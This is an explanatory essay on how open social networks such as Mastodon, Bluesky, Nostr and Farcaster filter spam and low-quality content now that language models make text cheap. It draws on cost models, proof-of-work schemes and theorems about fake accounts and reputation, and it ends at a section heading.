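# How open social networks filter spam and low-quality content when language models make it cheap

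## Open social networks and the places where a filter can sit

An open social protocol is a published set of rules that lets independently run servers and apps share accounts, posts and follows. Email already works this way. A person with a mailbox at one provider can write to a person at another without either provider needing the other's permission. Four well-known open social protocols are ActivityPub, which the Mastodon software uses; the AT Protocol, which Bluesky Social used to build its microblogging app; Nostr; and Farcaster.

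One company owns the servers of X or Facebook and can remove a spammer for everybody, but no one has that power on an open network. Roth and Lai (2024), in *Securing Federated Platforms*, compared the moderation tools of open networks with those of the big companies and held group interviews with 32 developers, moderators and researchers. Much of the difficulty they describe comes from moderators' limited power beyond their own server. If a user on server A receives a harmful post from server B, A's moderators can hide or delete their own copy, but they can do little to make B's moderators act against the account that sent it.

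Filters that read messages used to catch a good deal of spam because bulk text was repetitive and clumsy. With a large language model, a program that writes fluent text on request, a spammer can now send every recipient a different, plausible message for almost nothing. How much this weakens a filter depends on whether it checks the text or something that a language model does not make easier to produce, such as a payment, a domain name or a follow from a genuine user.

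### Spam, farming and slop

Spam is unwanted content or activity that someone sends in bulk for gain, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In 2003, the programmer Simon Willison described a typical case, in which comments on other people's blogs linked to sellers of cheap Viagra only to raise those sellers in Google's results. Farming is posting, liking or following in order to collect rewards or inflate popularity. The standard example is Steemit, a network launched in 2016 that paid users in its own token. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of users colluded to exploit the payments and that the rewards became concentrated among a few of them. Slop is low-quality AI-generated content that a person publishes with little care, as when someone has a chatbot write a paragraph of commentary for each article he shares and posts it unread.

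Even a perfect detector of machine writing would get most of the following cases wrong. A single campaign can be both spam and slop. In July 2025 the blogger Aphyr, whom Willison quotes, suspected that a seller of market-research reports, or a subcontractor, was using a language model to write plausible applications for accounts on a Mastodon server and then to post slop that linked to the reports. But plenty of spam contains no machine-written text. In 2008 a Reddit user noticed a web design company copying the top-rated Reddit comment about an article and pasting it under the article itself, so that the company's link appeared with a relevant, human-written comment. Automated accounts can also be legitimate. Hachyderm's *Moderation Actions and Appeals Process* allows bots on that Mastodon server if they keep to a posting limit and use hashtags. Low-quality content can also come from well-meaning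 people. The moderator of the forum Hacker News said in 2024 that lame or mean comments from otherwise good users were a harder problem for him than spammers or bad actors.

Spammers and farmers both gain from a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many accounts that pass for separate people. Roth and Lai cite the researcher Camille François's point that deceptive behaviour lets a small number of actors have the apparent impact of a larger number. A network is Sybil-resistant if extra fake accounts give their owner little or no extra influence. It can offer free accounts and still meet this standard, but it becomes vulnerable when each account also gets its own vote, reward or chance to reach a stranger.

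Usenet and email, two older open networks, faced these problems first. Usenet, a system of discussion groups that opened in 1980, passed posts from server to server with no central owner. Its readers kept killfiles, lists of authors and subjects that their software hid. Some groups had a moderator who approved each post. Volunteers sent out cancel messages, which deleted spam on servers that accepted them, and administrators could jointly drop all posts from a provider that tolerated spammers. Email administrators began to share blocklists of sending machines in the late 1990s. Statistical filters followed. They use sorted mail to learn which words suggest that a message is spam, and in 2003 Willison credited the programmer Paul Graham's essays with the surge of interest in them. Email's protocol is still open, but a few large providers, chiefly Google and Microsoft, now filter mail for a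 great many people, and senders everywhere have to follow their rules. Since February 2024 Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them and keep the rate of spam complaints below 0.3%. Anyone may still run a mail server, and other organisations still run their own filters, but most senders need Gmail to accept their messages.

### Four routes from author to reader

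ActivityPub, which the web's main standards body was drafting in 2017 (W3C, 2017), most closely resembles email. The sender's app places a post in an outbox on the sender's server. If an addressee has an account elsewhere, the sender's server delivers the post to that person's inbox, as O'Reilly's *The ActivityPub Protocol* explains, and the addressee's app reads it from there. An account on somebody else's Mastodon server usually costs nothing, but the server's administrator can refuse it. Anyone who wants no administrator can run their own server for the price of a domain name and a machine, and open as many accounts as the machine will hold. The standard has no specific mechanism against spam and only recommends that servers filter incoming posts, in a passage that the ActivityPub Trust & Safety Taskforce's *Initial Report* quotes.

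The AT Protocol splits the work among more parties. Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024), in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*, most of them Bluesky staff, describe the path:

1. The author's posts, likes and follows go into a signed repository on a personal data server, or PDS.
2. A relay, which on this network means a service that merges all servers' posts into one stream, checks the signatures and publishes the result for anyone to read.
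3. An App View reads the stream, counts likes, gathers replies into threads and supplies the finished pages to the reader's app.
4. Labelers and feed generators read the same stream. A labeler attaches public tags such as "spam" to posts or accounts, and a feed generator picks posts for a particular feed.

A new identity is free here too, since Bluesky gives out names that end in .bsky.social. The operator of a PDS can refuse an account, but a small PDS can run on a Raspberry Pi, and its owner can open accounts on it at will. Each name is tied to a permanent identifier, and one central directory holds the identifier records for most users. The directory cannot alter an identity without a valid signature, though it could fail to answer lookups.

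A Nostr user's identity is a public key, which the user's software generates along with a matching secret key. The software signs each post with the secret key and sends it to several relays, which are servers that store and pass on posts. Each reader's software has its own list of relays, from which it requests posts by the keys the reader follows. Relays do not exchange posts with one another, so two people with no relay in common cannot converse. Making a new identity takes a moment of computing, and nobody can prevent it. In *nostr*, the network's pseudonymous creator, fiatjaf, says the design is meant to let a user banned by one relay keep the same key and followers and continue posting through other relays.

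Farcaster charges a fee to register. A user calls a smart contract, a program on the Optimism blockchain, which assigns a numbered account to the user's Ethereum address and requires the user to rent one unit of storage for a year, for a few dollars. Neynar's *Contracts Overview*, part of the network's developer documentation, gives spam prevention as the reason for the rent. The contract's administrators set the price, and anyone who pays it can register. Neynar notes that an address may own only one account at a time, but a person can generate any number of addresses, so only the fee limits how many accounts one person can register. Posts are stored off the blockchain. The author's app signs them and sends them to a network of servers called Snapchain, which Neynar describes as the store for most user activity, and other users' apps fetch them from there. Under the rules that Kleppmann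 and colleagues reported in 2024, an account that exceeded its storage lost its oldest messages, which hardly penalizes spam that achieves its purpose within an hour.

### One reply and five filters

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of a bicycle she has restored, and an account opened that morning replies with praise and a link to a shop that takes money and ships nothing. A reply is a good test of a spam filter because it reaches a person who never chose to hear from the sender. In 2008, Twitter's founders believed that spam would never be a real problem because people choose whom they follow. Del Harvey, who worked on safety there, recalled thinking they were very innocent (quoted by Willison). *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of the posts Bluesky's own moderation service labelled as spam in 2025 were replies.

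The first chance to stop the reply comes when the spammer opens the account. By default, Mastodon requires a confirmed email address and limits sign-ups from one internet address. Administrators can also close registration or approve each applicant, as Fedi.Tips' *Controlling sign-ups on your Mastodon server* explains. Mastodon warns administrators that dedicated spammers will get past the defaults. It suggests looking up the email domains behind a burst of sign-ups, because many domains often lead back to a single mail server, which the administrator can block. Nobody can overrule an administrator who refuses an applicant, but the spammer can try another server. A stricter check may also shift the work to other people. When the classified-ads site Craigslist began to verify some posters by telephone in 2008, spammers set up free ringtone sites and got visitors to take the verification calls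 for them.

Next, the bicycle owner's server has to accept the reply. On Mastodon, its administrator can act against the sender's account or against every account on the sender's server. If the administrator limits a server, its accounts are hidden from public view for everyone who does not already follow them, and notifications from them go to a filtered list by default. The administrator can undo this without lasting harm. If the administrator suspends the server, which is called defederation, every follow between the two servers is deleted, and lifting the suspension does not restore them. At least two servers suspended mastodon.social, the flagship Mastodon server, without realising this during a wave of spam in 2023, according to sunny.garden's *Spam Comes To The Fediverse* (2023). The Mastodon server's post advised that a limit should be enough against spam in direct messages. Administrators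 can also import a blocklist, a shared file of servers to block. Users who disagree with any of these choices can only try to persuade the administrator or move to another server. A user punished by their own server's moderators can appeal once, within 20 days, and the moderators of the same server decide the appeal.

On the AT Protocol, the sender's PDS and the relay can each suspend an account, and a relay can refuse an entire PDS. In *AT Moderation Architecture*, on bnewbold.net, Bluesky protocol engineer Bryan Newbold describes responses that escalate with the abuse. A little unwanted promotion gets a label, while a larger amount gets the account suspended. Spam that uses a lot of bandwidth justifies action at the relay, and relays may refuse to connect to a PDS that exists for abuse. In general the stronger responses are harder to evade, but a user suspended by a PDS can restore the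 account in every app by moving to a new PDS, as Bluesky's Paul Frazee points out in a post on pfrazee. Frazee was surprised to discover that Bluesky enforced its own suspensions this way, and announced a change to labels except for illegal content and network abuse. Getting around a relay's refusal requires a different relay, which an organisation could afford to run, if not most hobbyists. Kleppmann and colleagues cite a cost of $153 a month in July 2024 for maintaining a live copy of all the network's repositories.

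Nostr relays set their own terms, and fiatjaf says they "are not meant to be public or free." Nostr's *NIP-11 Relay Information Document* defines how a relay announces its policy. An operator can require a login, a place on an approved list, a payment, or proof of work, which is a computation that a sender must perform before the relay accepts a message. The relay nostr.wine charges 18,888 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) for admission. A rejected sender gets a short standard code defined in Nostr's *NIP-01 Basic protocol flow description*, such as "blocked", "rate-limited" or "pow" for too little work. A rejected spammer can publish on another relay, but a reader will see the message only if her software looks there, so her list of relays is also a filter. Farcaster's servers require less, but a valid message must still be signed with a key that the account has registered.

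The third place for a filter is a labelling service. The AT Protocol has taken labelling furthest, since anyone can run a labeler there. Bluesky's own labeler applies by default to everyone who uses its app, while users have to find and subscribe to the others. Each label by default hides the post, warns the reader before showing it, or only displays a badge. The labeler chooses the label, but the reader can usually change the action or click through the warning. The company behind an app can remove that choice by making certain labelers compulsory, and readers who object would have to switch apps. An App View operator can also block a post outright for every app that relies on that App View, regardless of the post's labels.

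Precision and recall measure how well a filter of this sort works. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of deserving items that the filter flags. If 10,000 replies include 100 pieces of spam, and a labeler flags 50 replies of which 40 are spam, its precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its recall is 40/100, or 40%. A labeler that flags only blatant cases will tend to have high precision and low recall, while one that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless. Singh and colleagues put Bluesky's service at 0.837 for precision and 0.222 for recall in 2025, but those figures cover all the harms it labels, not just spam, and the researchers themselves were the judges. How much precision a filter needs depends on where it sits. A reader can get past a mistaken label with a click, according to bnewbold.net's defence of automatic labelling, whereas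 a mistaken suspension of a server destroys follows that people can only restore one at a time.

Ranking affects whether readers see a reply that has passed the earlier filters. Bluesky's users can choose among tens of thousands of feeds, and the person who runs a feed decides what goes into it. A feed that draws only on a hand-kept list of accounts excludes everyone else. Mastodon advertises that it has no such algorithms, so ranking protects its users very little. On Nostr, the reader's own software chooses what to show. In all these cases, a reader who dislikes the ranking can pick another feed or app. For the shop's reply, the order within the thread matters most. An app that puts the most-liked replies first will place it near the bottom, unless the shop raises its position by liking it from fifty other accounts.

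The last place a filter can sit is in the reader's own settings. Mastodon's *Dealing with unwanted content* covers keyword filters, muting and blocking. Bluesky users can also mute and block, either one account at a time or by subscribing to a list that someone else keeps. A mute changes only what the person who sets it sees. A block on Bluesky also affects other readers, because the App View drops any later reply from the blocked account for everyone, so blocks have to be public. Readers can use these settings to hide content that others would let through, but they can't restore what others have already removed, and some of Bluesky's filters apply whatever the user prefers.

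All of these except the keyword filter depend on someone having encountered the spammer before, so they don't catch an account that is only a few hours old. The bicycle owner can get round this on Bluesky by accepting replies only from people she follows. Secure Scuttlebutt, an older network without central servers, had a looser version of that rule. By default, it showed users only content from within three steps of them in the follow graph, the network of who follows whom. Kleppmann and colleagues rejected Scuttlebutt's rule for Bluesky because they wanted strangers to be able to talk to each other. Such a rule blocks the shop's link, but it also blocks a question from a stranger who is restoring the same bicycle.

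## Cost models: what fees and proof of work can deter once text is nearly free

A spammer who is in it for the money keeps going only while the responses bring in more than the posts cost. Suppose an account makes n posts before somebody removes it. Each post has a chance r of drawing a paying response, and a response is worth v to the spammer. Setting up the identity costs c_id, and each post costs c_text to write and c_post to publish. The account pays for itself if

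n·r·v > c_id + n(c_text + c_post)

An account profits only if its average post earns more than c_id/n + c_text + c_post. The n posts share the cost of the identity, so an account that moderators remove early has to earn more from each one.

Language models directly lower c_text. They can also raise r, because a reply that mentions the colour of the restored bicycle is more likely to get a click than one pasted under a thousand photographs. They do not change registration fees, domain name prices or the time a computation takes. The number of posts, n, depends mostly on moderators and filters, though a moderator who used to spot spam by its clumsy wording may take longer to catch a fluent account. Models also lower one part of c_id, because they can write the application that some servers require, as apparently happened in the market-research campaign of July 2025.

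Some invented but plausible numbers show how much this matters. Let an identity cost $2 and publishing cost nothing.

| Who writes the posts | Posts before removal | Identity cost per post | Text cost per post | Each post must earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writer | 200 | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.11 |
| Language model | 200 | $0.01 | $0.0001 | about $0.01 |
| Language model | 20 | $0.10 | $0.0001 | about $0.10 |

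With a paid writer, the fee is a minor expense, and doubling it from $2 to $4 raises what each post must earn from 11 cents to 12. With a model, the fee is nearly the whole cost, so doubling it nearly doubles what each post must earn. Faster removal works just as well. If moderators catch the account after 20 posts instead of 200, machine-written spam has to earn about as much per post as hand-written spam did when accounts lasted 200 posts.

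The text price in the table is realistic for 2026. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. gentic.news' *LLM API Pricing 2026* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the cheapest capable models, at $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written. At those rates, reading 500 tokens of instructions and conversation and writing a 40-token reply would cost about $0.00008. The best models cost far more. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, gives $8 and $40 per million for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the same reply would cost a little over half a cent. A model that reasons at length before answering costs even more, since providers charge for those tokens too. A spammer who makes 200 posts per account could still use one of the best models for short replies and would need to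 earn less than two cents a post to break even.

### What a language model saves a propagandist

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate c_text. It covers state propaganda, but writers cost the same per hour for commercial spam. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations suggested that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser drew at random from those ranges and got an average cost of $0.44 per post, with extremes of $0.06 and $1.91, so the $0.10 in the table assumes cheap labour.

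Musser assumed that in most campaigns a person would still check each post before it went out. Whether the model saves money then depends on two numbers. One is how many times faster a person can review a post than write it, which Musser set between 2 and 10, based mostly on studies of programmers. The other is the share of the model's posts that are usable. If reviewing is four times faster than writing, the model saves money once more than about a quarter of its posts are usable. A quarter was also the average threshold across Musser's 10,000 random draws. With three-quarters usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs. The uncertainty range for the savings is $430,000 to $9.4 million.

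In 2023, GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens written. The best models now cost $40, and DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.28. But putting current prices into Musser's formula only slightly lowers the cost of a usable post. If three-quarters of the posts are usable and the model's charge per post falls from Musser's average of about a cent to $0.0001, that cost falls from about 13 cents to about 12, nearly all of which is the reviewer's wages.

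Spammers save the most when they stop reviewing posts. In 2023, Musser thought this unlikely for most campaigns but workable where the quality of individual posts hardly matters, as when the aim is only to distract. Much link spam also fits this description, because a clumsy post still carries the link. The drop from 11 cents to one cent in the table therefore applies to spammers who post without review, while someone building a believable political persona may still be paying a person to read the output.

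Companies that sell access to models could push c_text back up by catching spammers, but open models limit how far. Musser assumed that each detection takes a worker between half an hour and two hours to get around. The labor costs add up if the operator of a spam campaign has no other model to use. But if the operator can download an open model that performs 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to a campaign of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents per post, because beyond that point switching is cheaper.

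Musser's model leaves out c_id and assumes that the organisation already has its accounts. Musser concedes in a footnote that maintaining many accounts often costs more than producing the content. If so, language models have reduced the smaller of the two costs.

### What a response is worth

Spammers don't publish financial accounts, so r and v are harder to learn than the costs. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) estimated them by infiltrating Storm, a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal operator. The researchers ran eight machines that relayed instructions within the botnet, and used them to change the links in spam that Storm was already sending. The new links led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's site, which recorded any attempt to buy.

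Over 26 days, Storm's machines tried to send 347.6 million of these pharmacy emails, and mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them. The emails produced 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in total. In the break-even condition, r was about one in 12 million and v was about $98, so the average email earned $0.000008. Hired spammers at the time charged a little under $80 per million emails, ten times what a million of these emails brought in. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, because paying someone else to send the emails would have lost money.

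Even with a cheap language model such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, forty tokens cost $0.000011, more than the average Storm email earned. Storm already varied its wording for almost nothing by filling templates from word lists. Bulk email had a c_text close to zero long before language models. Models have made it cheap to produce spam that a person previously had to write individually, such as a reply to a particular photograph or an application to a particular server.

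To earn the one cent per post in the table's second row from $98 purchases, a spammer posting such replies needs one sale in about 9,700 posts, some 1,300 times Storm's rate. But r is the product of two rates, clicks per post and purchases per click. About one visitor in 376 to the fake pharmacy tried to buy. If a shop does that well with its visitors, the spammer needs one click for every 26 posts, which is a low rate for public replies that hundreds of people may see. If moderators remove the account after 20 posts, the spammer needs about ten clicks for every 26 posts.

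This gives only a sense of scale. Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against using their rates to justify assumptions elsewhere, and a public reply can reach many more people than an email. Reported response rates also vary enormously. They cite a 2003 press investigation of a spammer who made one sale of a herbal stimulant for every 2,800 messages, more than 4,000 times Storm's rate. Anyone arguing that a given fee will work, or that it won't, can probably find a campaign with a value of r that supports the claim.

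### Proof of work, step by step

A fee needs a payment system, which many people who run open networks would rather not have. Proof of work instead raises c_post by requiring a calculation that is slow to perform and quick to check. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this for email in 1992, with a central authority holding a secret key. Adam Back's Hashcash, from 1997, needs no authority. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The sender combines the recipient's address, the time and a counter, and changes the counter until the hash begins with a required number of zeros. The recipient checks the answer with one calculation and rejects it if it is old, addressed to someone else or already used.

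Nostr's *NIP-13* adapts the idea to social posts, which Nostr calls notes:

1. The author's app adds a tag to the note that contains a counter and a target, for example 21.
2. It hashes the note, tag included. On Nostr this hash already serves as the note's ID.
3. If the ID, written in binary, does not begin with 21 zeros, the app changes the counter and tries again. Each try has one chance in 2²¹ of success, so it takes about 2.1 million tries on average.
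4. The app then signs the note and sends it. A relay or a reader's app counts the zeros and decides whether they are enough.

Each extra zero doubles the expected work. About one in a thousand notes that a spammer mines to 20 zeros will have 30 by luck. The tag includes the sender's target so that a reader who requires 30 can refuse those notes, whose target was only 20.

Hashcash requires a separate computation for each recipient, but on Nostr the work is done once per note. The author can then send that note to any number of relays, so a spammer does the work once for a broadcast and repeats it only for separate replies. The note's ID also doesn't depend on the author's signature, so another machine can do the work for a fee. Nostr recommends this for phones, which have limited battery life, but spammers can hire the same service.

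*Proof of work*, a chapter of a programming tutorial for Nostr, estimates that computing a hash with 20 leading zero bits takes a second or two on modern hardware, and adds that the method is no substitute for moderation. A person can tolerate that delay for each post. A thousand posts would take half an hour or so, but that much computing costs very little.

### Can any puzzle stop spammers and spare everyone else?

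In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated in two ways how hard an email puzzle would have to be to deter spammers, starting with the spammer's budget. A $500 computer that lasts a thousand days costs about $1 a day, including electricity and a connection, and a spammer might want another $1 a day in wages. Spammers were then charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per email, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and sellers of mortgages or fake medicines could afford to pay that again. At 0.1 cents per email, a spammer would cover the $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day. To limit a machine to that many, the puzzle must take 43 seconds per email.

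In the second calculation, spammers steal their computing power by hijacking machines. If they controlled a million machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. Each message would then need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

Legitimate senders' machines sent an average of about 60 emails a day, excluding mailing lists, so a limit of 250 allows only about four times normal use. The limit of 2,000 allows about eight times normal use once Laurie and Clayton account for spammers buying fast machines. They then looked at a day's records for some 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Based on daily totals, the puzzles would have stopped 0.6% or 1.6% of legitimate senders, depending on which calculation set the limit. The figures rose to 5% or 13% based on hourly totals, because a spammer's machine runs all night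 while many people switch theirs on shortly before they write emails.

Storm's figures weaken one half of this argument. Laurie and Clayton had only press reports of response rates and assumed 0.003%, about 370 times the rate that researchers who infiltrated Storm later measured. A spammer who earned as much per email as Storm's pharmacy campaign and paid $1 a day for a machine would have to send about 127,000 emails a day from it to break even, and a 0.7-second puzzle for each email would have made that impossible. The theft argument is stronger, because Storm ran on other people's computers and its operators had no such bill to pay.

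On the same dollar-a-day machine, two seconds of Nostr's proof of work costs $0.00002, and even the 346-second puzzle costs only 0.4 cents. Matching the ten cents a writer used to cost would take 2.4 hours of computing per post. So proof of work at a difficulty people will tolerate can limit mass posting and protect a relay from having to store it, but it hardly deters a reply that earns a cent.

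Back (2004), who created Hashcash, objected at once. In *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, he pointed out that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for the first message between strangers. Laurie (2004) replied under the same title that the aim had been to find out whether proof of work helps on its own, and that such schemes might change the calculation but would add a lot of complexity.

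Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, accepted most of the numbers but dropped the assumption that everyone faces the same puzzle. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new sender must spend 350 seconds of computation on each email. After 14 emails without a spam flag, the requirement falls to 10 seconds. One flagged message returns it to 350 seconds for the next 14 emails. In a simulation that assumed a filter catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail, a spammer averaged about 349 seconds per email and an ordinary sender about 52.

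Those error rates came from companies that sold filters, and fluent machine-written text makes them harder to believe. A network that adopted the scheme could tolerate a filter that missed a lot of machine-written spam, but not one that mistook people for machines. Under the same rule, a spammer facing a filter that caught only 10% of spam would still spend roughly 270 seconds per message, since 14 messages in a row would escape it less than a quarter of the time. A filter that wrongly flagged 5% of honest mail would raise the ordinary sender's average to about 180 seconds.

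Liu took the idea further in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), proposing a rule close to Back's under which known contacts do no work and strangers either do more than 400 seconds of work or find someone to introduce them. By then the two sides mostly agreed, because both held that a uniform puzzle fails, and the schemes of Liu and Camp use the sender's record to separate spammers from everyone else. Liu also admitted that every model of this kind assumes universal adoption, which email never came near. Clayton recalled in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that in 2004 Bill Gates was promising to deal with spam within months, once Microsoft's own system, Penny Black, had caught on.

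Another way to spare honest users is to adjust the amount of work to the threat. Gupta, Saia and Young (2017) designed a general protocol for this in *Proof of Work Without All the Work*, arguing that older schemes keep honest machines computing constantly, even when nobody is attacking. This reduces wasted work between attacks, but during an attack the work must still be hard enough to deter attackers without overburdening honest users.

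### When spam is worth more than conversation

The pseudonymous moonsettler raised a more basic objection to charging by the post in *The Spam problem of Bitcoin and Unpermissioned Broadcast Networks in general*, arguing that a price cannot deter spam on Nostr if a post is worth more to the spammer than sharing a thought is to anybody else. Raising the price would drive ordinary users away first. Another participant, gmaxwell, agreed about Nostr, saying that most messages there have almost no value to their senders, so the network cannot charge more than a tiny amount.

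Whether this objection is right depends on how much the spam earns. Storm's emails earned less than a thousandth of a cent each. At that price, someone who posts 20 times a day would pay about six cents a year, so a charge could have driven out such spam with little effect on other users. But a fraud that finds one victim in 10,000 posts and takes $1,000 from each earns ten cents a post, and a charge that high would cost the same user $730 a year. The objection therefore holds for the spam that does the most harm to its victims. Language models make this problem worse because spammers can put the money they save on writing toward the charge.

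A one-time charge for an identity can cost a spammer far more per post than an honest user, because moderation cuts the spammer's account short. Suppose an honest user pays $2 and posts five times a day for two years. Each post costs about a twentieth of a cent. A spammer who pays the same $2 and is removed after 20 posts pays ten cents per post, about 180 times as much. moonsettler concedes that most of the internet has gone this way, making identities costly and punishing the ones that misbehave, but objects that this has reduced privacy. Paying a fee doesn't have to reveal a user's name, though paying by card usually does.

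How well an identity fee deters spam therefore depends on how reliably moderators remove spammers. If nobody removes a spammer, the fee per post falls towards zero as they keep posting. If moderators remove honest people by mistake, those people lose their money as well as their account. A spammer who can steal established accounts doesn't pay the fee.

The break-even condition applies only to people who are after money, since v can't be stated in dollars for a harasser or a government. The man who posts unread chatbot commentary on every article he shares already has an account and expects no income from it, so no fee on new accounts will stop him. For a farmer, the network sets r and v when it decides what to pay for a post, and it can lower them without charging anyone. The condition also treats its terms as fixed, although they affect one another, since more spam makes readers warier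 and a higher fee makes stolen accounts more attractive. It can show that one kind of account loses money, but it can't predict how much spam a network will have at a given price. Predicting that requires evidence from a network that has changed its price, and Farcaster's fee cuts are the nearest thing to such an experiment.

### Fifty Canadian dollars a year

CoSocial.ca, a Mastodon server owned by a Canadian co-operative, charges far more than any of the fees above. CoSocial's *It's Happening!* sets membership at CAD$50 a year to cover moderation and servers, and doesn't mention spam. The fee still deters spammers, because an account that lasted 20 posts would have to earn CAD$2.50 from each one to recover it.

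Tim Bray, who helps run the server, described its first two years in *Two Cosocialist Years* (2025). Applicants say briefly why they want to join, a moderator checks that they applied from a Canadian internet address, and then the applicants pay. The process takes about five minutes of effort. Bray calls moderating the server "dead easy". None of the reports about members had been really worrying, and moderators had asked someone a handful of times to consider that they were irritating people. Only two members had chosen not to renew.

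The fee does not account for all of this. Bray thinks that having to apply keeps out most of the trouble and that the fee deals with the rest. The server also had fewer than 200 members. Paid Nostr relays similarly rely on an entrance fee, but without considering where the applicant lives.

The fee also keeps other people out. mastodon.help's *Single Instance view* showed 324 users in October 2026, 200 of them active in the past month. In late 2025, all of the co-operative's income came from members' fees and contributions, and CoSocial (2025) told members that it needed more revenue and more people. The fee only stops spammers from posting as CoSocial members. Anyone with a free account on another server can still reply to members, unless the moderators have blocked that server.

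## Formal results on reputation and fake accounts

A network can charge a fee so that each fake account costs money, or it can keep accounts free and make fakes useless by giving an account influence only once other people trust it. Economists and computer scientists have proved several theorems about how well the second approach can work.

### Telling strangers apart

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur named the attack and asked whether a computer can tell, without a central authority, that two unfamiliar accounts belong to different parties. The model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography works. An account can be a key, as on Nostr, and one party can hold any number of keys.

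Two accounts can prove they have separate owners only by doing something one owner couldn't do alone, which means using up computing power, storage or bandwidth. Suppose each newcomer has a minute to solve a puzzle, and the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old phone. The whole proof of Douceur's first lemma is that a machine 100 times faster than the phone can solve 100 puzzles in that minute and pass as 100 people.

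The limit of 100 holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If newcomers take it one at a time, the attacker can reuse the same machine to solve one puzzle after another and create an unlimited number of accounts. Proof of work can therefore slow down a spammer on Nostr, but it can't be used to count people. Storage is a partial exception, because the examiner can keep asking for pieces of the stored data. But the test only works if it fills most of each user's disk, and honest users would have to give up that space permanently.

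Vouching doesn't prevent fake accounts either. Suppose a network admits anyone whom q existing members vouch for. An attacker with enough machines to get q accounts through the direct test can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one weak machine can pass under a new name with each group of q members. With 10,000 honest members and q = 10, the attacker gets 1,000 fake accounts.

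To rule all this out, everyone would need nearly equal resources, the whole network would have to run its tests at the same time, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity would have to exceed the number of attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes the weakness of peer-to-peer networks to the lack of admission control and of any trusted authority.

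Some systems implicitly depend on a central authority. Mastodon's default limit on sign-ups from one internet address works only because central bodies hand out addresses and most people can't get thousands of them. The AT Protocol has a central directory, but it doesn't check whether an identity's owner has others. An authority that did check would need some way to examine people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person process. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to carry out that process on a large scale.

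The theorem only partly applies to social networks. It concerns complete strangers and counts every duplicate identity as a failure, but a social network can still work with a million fake accounts if nobody sees them. Users also start with some knowledge of each other, because they already follow people they trust.

### Why newcomers get a poor reception

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied people who use one name at a time but can drop it whenever it acquires a bad reputation. In each round of their model, members of a large group meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters get nothing. After each round, a fraction α of the group leaves and the same number of new people join. Everyone can look up the full record attached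 to a name.

Members cooperate if names are permanent, because they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if new names are free, a member can cheat, take the payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer. The group can prevent this only by making newcomers worse off than established members by at least the one extra unit that cheating brings.

Friedman and Resnick call their solution "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established members, who sometimes cheat them. When few people leave each round, cheating newcomers about half the time is enough to deter members from cheating and coming back as newcomers. A cheated newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, so a newcomer's expected loss is about one unit, which cancels the gain from cheating. Established members get half of that unit, and no one gets the other half.

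"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" proves that no stable arrangement does significantly better than mistreating newcomers if the group is large and people occasionally make mistakes. Established members must do better on average than newcomers, or they could gain by cheating and returning under new names. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to members. Mistreating newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little in a group of thousands, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

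The best average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of people who leave each round, compared with 1 when names are permanent. The loss comes from distrust of newcomers and grows with turnover. It is half a percent if people stay for 100 rounds on average and 14% if they stay for four.

An app that hides replies from new accounts imposes dues of this kind on newcomers, including the stranger with a question about restoring bicycles. The model can't measure the loss on a real network, where conversation isn't a game with four outcomes. It also assumes that dues burden a cheat as much as anyone else. But while an honest newcomer who has to post for a month to almost no audience loses a month of conversation, a spammer can put a thousand accounts through the same month at once, with a language model writing the small talk, and lose very little.

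Friedman and Resnick also considered two replacements for dues. The first is an entry fee, which lets members trust newcomers immediately but burdens some people more than others. In one of their examples, a fee burdens wealthy players a hundredth as much as poor ones, so a fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out. The other is an intermediary that signs one name for each person in each community without seeing the name, so it can't connect the name to the person. In the model, this restores full cooperation without a fee, but it requires the kind of authority that is necessary under Douceur's theorem.

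### Copying the whole network

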